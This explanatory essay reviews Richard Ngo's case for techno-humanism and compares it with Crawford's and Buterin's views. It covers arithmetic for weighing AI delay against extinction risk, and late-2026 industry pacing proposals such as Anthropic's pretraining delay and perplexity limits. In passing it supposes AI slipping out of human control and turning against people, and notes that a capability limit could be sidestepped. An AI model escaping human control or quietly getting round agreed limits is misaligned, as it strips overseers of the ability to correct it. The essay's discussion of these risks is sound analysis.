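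Voting theory also raises a problem for the phrase "our values". Suppose one voter ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group has no consistent ranking even though each member does. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no voting rule can always turn individual rankings into a consistent group ranking, respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options only by how voters rank those two, and avoid making one voter a dictator. So a perfect science of each person's values could still leave open what "we" value.

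Bargaining theory offers a way to compromise without a group ranking. In John Nash's solution, two sides choose the deal that maximizes (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), where u is what each side gets from the deal and d is what it would get without one. If two sides who value money equally are dividing $100, and without a deal the first would have $40 and the second nothing, the first should get $70 and the second $30. The first gets more because it would do better without a deal. Animals and future people can't bargain, so reformers would have to decide on other grounds whether to represent them.

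### Checking what AI discovers

Ngo's last example is a set of protocols for testing AI-generated knowledge. They are meant to avoid repeating the replication crises in psychology and other fields, where scientists reran experiments and could not reproduce many published results.

Mathematics in 2026 is probably the best test so far. Mathematicians can write a proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program will check every step. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and it withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), so about 400 did not.

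A proof that passes a formal check is correct, no matter who or what wrote it. People still need to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant, but that is usually much quicker than checking a long argument. So mathematicians already have the kind of protocol Ngo asked for when it comes to correctness.

In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao and colleagues (2026) accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Ngo has a similar worry about progress in general. People pick a measurable target because it usually goes along with what they care about, and then a powerful technology achieves the target without the thing they wanted.

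People can come to understand a result after it has been found. After a counterexample found with the AI model Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, Tao wrote *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) to make sense of it. But mathematicians can't do this for hundreds of results at once. Mathematics is also an easier case than the sort of knowledge techno-humanists most want, such as what makes a community thrive, because no program can check claims of that kind.

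Ngo expects the programme to sound too optimistic. He replies that economists and evolutionary biologists explained very complicated subjects with a few core insights, and that AI will help to find more. He adds that Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, succeeded beyond all expectations. Stack Overflow is now a weaker example, because the number of new questions has fallen by more than half since 2023, largely as programmers turned to chatbots.

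### AI as a teacher

The AI mentors that Ngo hopes for would help people "become better people and build a better civilization", without overriding human judgment.

Harari has described something similar with less enthusiasm. In an interview with Andreessen's firm, a16z, he imagined a single AI mentor that accompanies a student all day and replaces the separate teachers of history and mathematics. He also imagined a reader who lets Amazon choose a book, likes it, and gradually hands over bigger choices, such as where to work and whom to marry. If all the choices are good, he said, life becomes "like being a baby forever".

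No AI overrides anybody in Harari's example, so Ngo's condition doesn't rule it out. The word "teacher" helps rule it out, because a good teacher leaves students needing less help. But a company that sells AI mentors earns more from customers who keep coming back, and Ngo doesn't discuss who would build the mentors or how they would make money.

Ngo also doesn't describe how anyone would spend an ordinary day in this future, or what work, schools or government would be like. Bostrom's letter is more vivid, despite its own omissions. Ngo knows this detail is missing, and thinks techno-optimists should challenge techno-humanists to produce a compelling vision that people would fight for. Ngo also asks what it would look like for humanity to make consistently sensible decisions.

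Ngo has since tried to fill the gap with fiction. The title story of *The Gentle Romance*, a collection published in December 2025, follows one man through the transition to utopia. At first he wears augmented reality glasses with their AI assistant switched off, because he dislikes the thought of it watching and judging him. The story ends among distant stars. Unlike the essay, it gives a sense of how somebody might come to trust an AI and what that would feel like. A story can make such a future attractive, but it can't show that the future is likely, and readers can learn little from one man's life about how a whole society would govern itself.

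Ngo also promised that the blog's next post would argue that people can already see the broad outlines of where humanity is going and can use them to steer. Ngo does not appear to have published that post, at least not in the announced form.

### Objections to the label

Several LessWrong commenters agreed with much of the essay but disliked its framing. Ngo doesn't seem to have replied to them, so the best answers to their objections have to be inferred from the essay.

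One commenter said that techno-optimists already have humanist values, and that encouraging them might be better than starting a separate philosophy. The economics blogger Noah Smith had already argued in *Thoughts on techno-optimism* (2023), which includes the heading "Techno-optimism is humanism", that technology widens the choices a society has, and that humans should have as much choice as possible, even if they sometimes choose things that make them unhappy. He thinks good results depend on good policies. He also admits that his view requires societies to give individuals more freedom in the long run, and that China's digital surveillance seriously challenges it.

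Ngo's best answer is that Smith assumes humans will do the choosing. New technology could keep adding options while AI agents make more of the choices, in which case more choice for society would not mean more choice for people. Ngo and Smith do differ here, but about AI rather than about whether techno-optimists care about people.

Another commenter objected to techno-optimism itself, arguing that people who turn "technology is often good" into an ideology stop trying to find out what is true. The commenter thought Ngo was confusing this ideology with technological progress, and didn't want to add emotional attachment to a belief. Ngo could answer, based on the essay, that people need some idea of where they are going in order to steer, and that techno-humanists should let their opponents challenge them. But the objection also applies to techno-humanism, especially if it acquires a vision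 that people will fight for, and readers can accept all of Ngo's arguments about AI without adopting the label.

A third commenter asked whether humanism contributes to the mistreatment of animals, and said that something very like humanism laid the ideological foundation for the slave trade and the Holocaust. The history is mixed. Some European thinkers who praised human reason denied that Africans or women fully possessed it, while abolitionists campaigned with the question "Am I not a man and a brother?" Harari's use of the word "techno-humanism" is a further problem for Ngo. In a passage that Spiekermann quotes, Harari says that Hitler tried to create superhumans through selective breeding and ethnic cleansing, and that techno-humanism hopes to reach the same goal "far more peacefully".

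Ngo's best answer is that his moral concern isn't limited to humans, as the essay's passage on factory farming shows. But if progress is to serve human values, animals will benefit only as far as humans care about them. Smith sees the same problem in his own view, and says that humanity's choices may hurt animals because animals have no say in them.

### Crawford's techno-humanism

The commenter who thought techno-optimists were already humanists gave Jason Crawford's organization, Roots of Progress, as an example. Nine months after Ngo's essay, Crawford began serializing his book *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*. He does not appear to have taken the name from Ngo. In *On "techno-humanism"* (2024), Crawford says he wanted a name that combined the value of technology with human well-being as its goal, and that he looked for earlier uses only after thinking of the word.

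In *Announcing The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* (2024), Crawford defines techno-humanism as the view that science, technology and industry are good because they ultimately promote human well-being. He summarizes this as "material progress leads to human progress". Ngo would call this techno-optimism, and he thinks AI has made it unsafe to expect progress to work this way. Crawford, however, rejects complacent optimism and promises to face the problems that progress causes. He is also much less troubled than Ngo by the word "humanism". In *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto, wrapup and publishing announcement* (2025), Crawford describes one of his arguments as "radical anthropocentrism" and denies that nature has any intrinsic value.

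Crawford had planned to finish his book in December 2024, but he published the last chapter in October 2025. MIT Press plans to publish a revised version, which he expects in early 2027. After that, people new to the term "techno-humanism" will probably encounter Crawford's meaning before Ngo's.

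## How to weigh faster progress against the risk of losing control

Ngo writes that techno-optimists and techno-humanists agree about where humanity should end up, and disagree only about "the ordering of steps along the way". The order matters because waiting and rushing both do harm. Techno-optimists believe that slowing technology leads to millions of deaths, an "invisible graveyard" that even the politicians and bureaucrats most responsible for it ignore. Techno-humanists measure the harm of recklessness in "expected fractions of humanity's entire future", so they count a 1% chance of losing everything as losing a hundredth of the future.

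Ngo compares civilization to a child who fell over a lot as a toddler but was never in real danger, and who is now a teenager who drives fast, experiments with drugs and could wreck their life. The car is already accelerating, so Ngo would rather check the steering wheel, the brakes and the state of the driver than press the pedal harder. Ngo adds that civilization can't start over if this goes wrong. People who lose control to AI may never regain it, whereas a cure that comes a year late still saves everyone who falls ill afterwards.

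### A worked example

Ngo gives no figures for either cost, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose a year's delay in AI costs 6 million lives, about a tenth of the deaths in the world each year, because new medicines come a year later. The delay breaks even when

reduction in extinction risk = lives lost to the delay ÷ lives at stake.

With 8 billion living people at stake, that is 0.075 percentage points. If we also count a trillion future people who would never be born, it falls to about 0.0006 percentage points.

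Even the first figure is a low threshold. *My techno-optimism* (2023), by Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance that AI will kill everyone at 5–10% on average. If the risk is 5%, a year's delay has to remove only about a sixty-seventh of it to meet that threshold.

The more people AI would save, the more a delay must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years. If a year's delay led to 30 million more deaths, it would have to cut the risk by 0.375 percentage points. Amodei feels the harm of delay personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still argues for slowing down, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

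The formula doesn't show how much risk a year of delay would remove. It might remove none, if researchers waste the year, or add some, if a less careful developer uses the time to catch up. Counting the trillion future people doesn't help estimate this, and if the delay makes extinction more likely, counting them strengthens the case against delay.

### Why Ngo distrusts the arithmetic

Ngo accepts that "on a purely numerical level" the future far outweighs the present, since humanity might build an intergalactic civilization. But he calls this math "too blasé", because people have often used the same calculation to justify centralized power, totalitarianism and eventually atrocities.

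The example shows how easily that could happen. Suppose the policy killed 6 million people instead of causing a delay. With a trillion future people, the formula would still justify it if it cut extinction risk by six in a million, and nobody could check a claim that small. With ten quadrillion future people, the required reduction falls to six in ten billion. The answer then depends almost entirely on how many future people we assume, and evidence about AI hardly matters.

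Ngo instead proposes being "extremely, extremely careful" about letting appeals to humanity's whole future override time-tested principles, without ruling it out, and cooperating wherever possible. This gives little guidance for making decisions. Ngo doesn't say what evidence would justify an exception, and both supporters and opponents of a pause could agree to his proposal.

It helps to sort ways of slowing AI by how much liberty they override. A company that postpones its own training run takes away nobody's liberty, so ordinary cost-benefit reasoning seems good enough. A government that tracks everyone's computer chips needs a much stronger case. People who want a modest delay may not need to count the trillion future people, because protecting those alive today is enough to justify the delay if the risk is anywhere near 5% and the delay removes a small part of that risk.

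### What each side should ask of the other

Ngo wants techno-optimists to be more ambitious. They are used to seeing technology and markets as the solution to everything, but humanity's downfall might come from too much technology. Preventing that would take progress on things that have historically been hardest to improve, such as the quality of political decisions. Ngo also wants them to have more faith that growth will survive setbacks.

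Ngo guesses that techno-optimists would ask in return for the compelling vision that techno-humanists still lack, and for more respect for technology's record. People have consistently underrated what science could do. Ngo thinks this is because nobody can list breakthroughs in advance, since working out which ones are possible is often a large part of making them. He thinks people underrate liberty for a similar reason.

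This last challenge makes slowing progress harder to defend. If people reliably underestimate future breakthroughs, they will also underestimate the lives lost by delaying them, and the example's figure of 6 million may be much too low. But breakthroughs can also be weapons, and the same argument suggests that people will underestimate future weapons too.

### Would progress survive the brakes?

Techno-optimists fear stagnation, and Ngo agrees that there are signs of it in overregulation, local opposition to building and campaigns for degrowth. But Ngo thinks progress has followed an exponential curve for thousands of years, and such setbacks seem unlikely to change that. AI should speed up progress further, as AIs help to build better AIs. Ngo therefore likens slowing AI progress to braking before a sharp bend.

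Crawford, whose techno-humanism is closer to what Ngo calls techno-optimism, disagrees about the curve. In a June 2024 exchange with Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk magazine, he says that people in the progress movement see progress as "fragile, in need of constant protection". He says most inventive periods in history soon died out, and the Industrial Revolution was the first that kept going (Collier and Crawford, *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*). He also thinks progress has slowed over the last 50 years or so, partly because most people don't value it much.

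A century of stagnation barely shows on a chart that covers millennia, but at 6 million lives a year it would mean 600 million lives lost. So Ngo's curve gives little reassurance to anyone deciding how much to slow progress. It is also an odd argument for Ngo to make, since he has warned that a good record can mislead once the conditions behind it change.

Nuclear power is a better test because it shows how lasting restrictions affect a single technology. Collier, who is on the effective altruist side of the exchange, calls the overregulation of nuclear power in the United States a terrible mistake, and can "easily" imagine the AI safety movement making a similar one. The economy kept growing despite that mistake, but America mostly lost cheap nuclear power. AI has far more funding and competition than reactors had in the 1970s, so a short pause is unlikely to end its development. A permanent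 agency with the power to refuse approval might do more damage, which is why Crawford opposes one.

Crawford supports some restraints on progress. He wants developers to test models before release and monitor them afterwards, and he praises Underwriters Laboratories, which devised tests and standards for electrical parts, firefighting equipment and building materials in the late 19th and early 20th centuries. He credits this work with a dramatic fall in fires.

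### Brakes as something to invent

Underwriters Laboratories is close to what Ngo means by better "steering wheels" and "brakes". He says the existing ones are often "blunt cudgels", and wants people to use their ingenuity, including technology, to make them more discerning.

Ngo develops this in a later dialogue, "Meditations on Mot". The title is a response to Scott Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch", which blames many of the world's troubles on failures of coordination and personifies them as the god Moloch. In the dialogue, a character called Carl proposes a rival god, Mot, who stands for the lack of technology. Carl blames Mot whenever someone dies of a disease that nobody can cure yet. His friend Allen objects that no single force is holding technology back, because people start without it and inventing it is hard. Carl agrees, and says the same is true of coordination.

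Carl thinks Alexander treats coordination as though it meant putting one person in charge. He compares it to three other kinds of work:

- **Science**, because it needs ideas that seem strange at first. Carl thinks the limited liability company did as much to spread prosperity as the steam engine.
- **Engineering**, because a good idea still leaves people with years of work building trust, agreeing on standards and balancing interests.
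- **Security**, because somebody will try to hijack whatever they build. Fascist and communist despots both came to power by praising cooperation.

The comparison with security explains how Ngo can want more coordination and still strongly defend liberty, since a mechanism for slowing progress is badly designed if a dictator could seize it.

One commenter complained that Carl uses "technology" in two senses. At first he means hardware and medicine, such as wheels and vaccines, but later he includes social inventions such as companies and constitutions. Carl's claim that technology is easier to improve than coordination works only with the narrower meaning. The commenter doubted the claim even then, and wanted to see voting reform get as much capital as nuclear fusion before believing it.

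The same commenter argued that coordination failures come first, because how people coordinate determines which technologies they build, and in what order. This is the more serious objection. It means inventing a better brake is itself a coordination problem, since somebody has to pay for a tool that helps everyone, including competitors. Carl could reply that people invented companies and constitutions without solving coordination first, but those took centuries to develop, and we may not have that long with AI.

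Crawford dislikes the word "coordination" for another reason. A mob in San Francisco had recently set fire to a Waymo driverless car, and he found it odd to suggest that Waymo and the mob "just needed to 'coordinate' better". He has a point about people who want opposite things. But the AI companies are an easier case, because many of their employees say they want the same thing, a way to slow AI development. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says the world lacks the "technical and governance tools" to slow frontier AI development deliberately, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

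### Buterin's d/acc

Buterin also took a middle position in his reply to Andreessen, a month after Ngo. He calls it d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, especially those that work without a powerful central authority.

Buterin gives Switzerland as an example of why defense matters. Its mountains make it hard to invade, which helps it survive with a weak central government and frequent referendums. He wants technology to provide similar protection. Cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines would let people control a pandemic with less compulsion. Cryptography could let people prove they are citizens of a country without revealing who they are.

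Buterin agrees with Andreessen that a later technology often repairs the damage done by an earlier one, but says this takes deliberate effort. For example, the ozone layer is recovering because of international agreements such as the Montreal Protocol. A LessWrong commenter replied that all of Buterin's examples are problems people had years to notice and fix. A superintelligent AI that turned against people might leave them no time to build the next version.

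Buterin is much more specific than Ngo about what to build. An engineer could start work on an air filter right after reading Buterin's essay, but would first have to work out what Ngo's science of values needs from engineers. Buterin also makes decentralization one of the criteria a technology has to meet, which makes Ngo's warning about centralized power somewhat more concrete.

But the test depends on telling defensive technologies from offensive ones, which Ngo thinks is extremely hard to do in advance. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, also finds this "surprisingly difficult", because most technologies have both kinds of use. Collier gives a good example from Bostrom's essay introducing differential technological development, the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom thought people might have to build AGI faster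 to protect themselves from self-replicating nanotechnology. Buterin replies that unclear cases at the edges don't ruin the principle. His reply works for air filters, but AI is central to the debate.

Nielsen also asks who will pay for safety. Markets supply too little of it because it also benefits people who don't buy it, and Buterin doesn't explain how to change that. The makers of COVID vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. Andreessen treats such gaps as proof that innovators are philanthropists, but Nielsen thinks the world would be better off in the long run if those companies had made ten times the profit.

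Buterin admits that defensive technology "does not yet address" superintelligent AI. He tentatively suggests that people merge with it, starting with tools that keep a human involved at each step and then using brain-computer interfaces. Ngo thinks re-engineering brains is too far off to help soon, and would study the motives of AIs instead. Studying those motives is the main thing Ngo offers that d/acc lacks, because good defenses against attackers don't help people find out whether an AI they have put in charge of the defenses shares their values.

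Neither essay proposes a mechanism that could stop a dangerous AI project. In nine social media polls, Buterin asked his followers whether they would rather delay advanced AI by a decade or let one group monopolize it. A majority chose delay in every poll, and by at least two to one in seven. Nielsen points out that people who follow the founder of a decentralized currency are likely to dislike monopolies. Buterin has since become more interested in such mechanisms. In March 2026 he opposed Senator Bernie Sanders's call to halt AI data centers, but said it would be better to be able to cut computing power by 90–99% (Basu, *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call To Pause AI Data*, 2026).

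### Braking in late 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

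Amodei called six weeks, the length of the pretraining pause, "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but says it doesn't go far enough. The pause may delay dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, because Anthropic can meanwhile continue its smaller-scale research and its competitors don't have to wait at all.

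A smaller delay would also cause fewer deaths. If AI were set back by only three days, roughly 49,000 more people would die in the illustrative example. To save as many people alive today as it loses, the delay would have to cut extinction risk by about 0.0006 percentage points. Most of the benefit would have to come from what Anthropic does with the six weeks, such as making its weights harder to steal. So even a delay that short could be worthwhile, though it would give other companies and governments almost no time to prepare.

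Anthropic also adopted a second, shorter delay. For the first 14 days after training each new frontier model, it will not use that model for research into making AI more capable. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect of such waits using the AI Futures Project's model. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait, the low end of what Amodei wants for the whole industry, delayed it by 126. The delays add up because the wait repeats with every new model, but the effect is limited because researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

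Olle Häggström finds the 14 days absurdly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he imagines driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 would be more accurate, and he wants to stop the car. Ngo's driver has an easier decision, because he can see the bend and choose a safe speed for it. If nobody understands how AI motivations develop, as Ngo believes, then Häggström's fog is the better comparison, and Ngo's premises seem to support braking harder than "carefully braking" suggests.

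Lifland also wants much more time. Amodei thinks that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would probably take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would require an international deal. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the US is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the US resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race.

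These brakes are too weak to settle Ngo's disagreement with Crawford. Progress can easily survive a delay of a few days or weeks, and that is little evidence about whether it could survive one of several years. But Anthropic's delay has a planned end, so it is less likely to persist than the rules on nuclear power.

On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the shared measure (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so better models have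 lower scores. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

A shared number would make an agreement easier to check, but this one could miss large gains in capability. Companies also train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, which can make them much more capable without making them better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build the kind of agent the limit was meant to prevent.

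The companies also have a reason to cheat. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do better by cooperating, but each does better still by betraying the other. Carl warns in Ngo's dialogue that real coordination problems are very different from such puzzles. AI companies can watch each other, respond to cheating and accept inspectors. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei has proposed that evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. Such inspectors could make a promise to slow down believable, which neither a six-week delay nor a perplexity limit does by itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing"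 instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.
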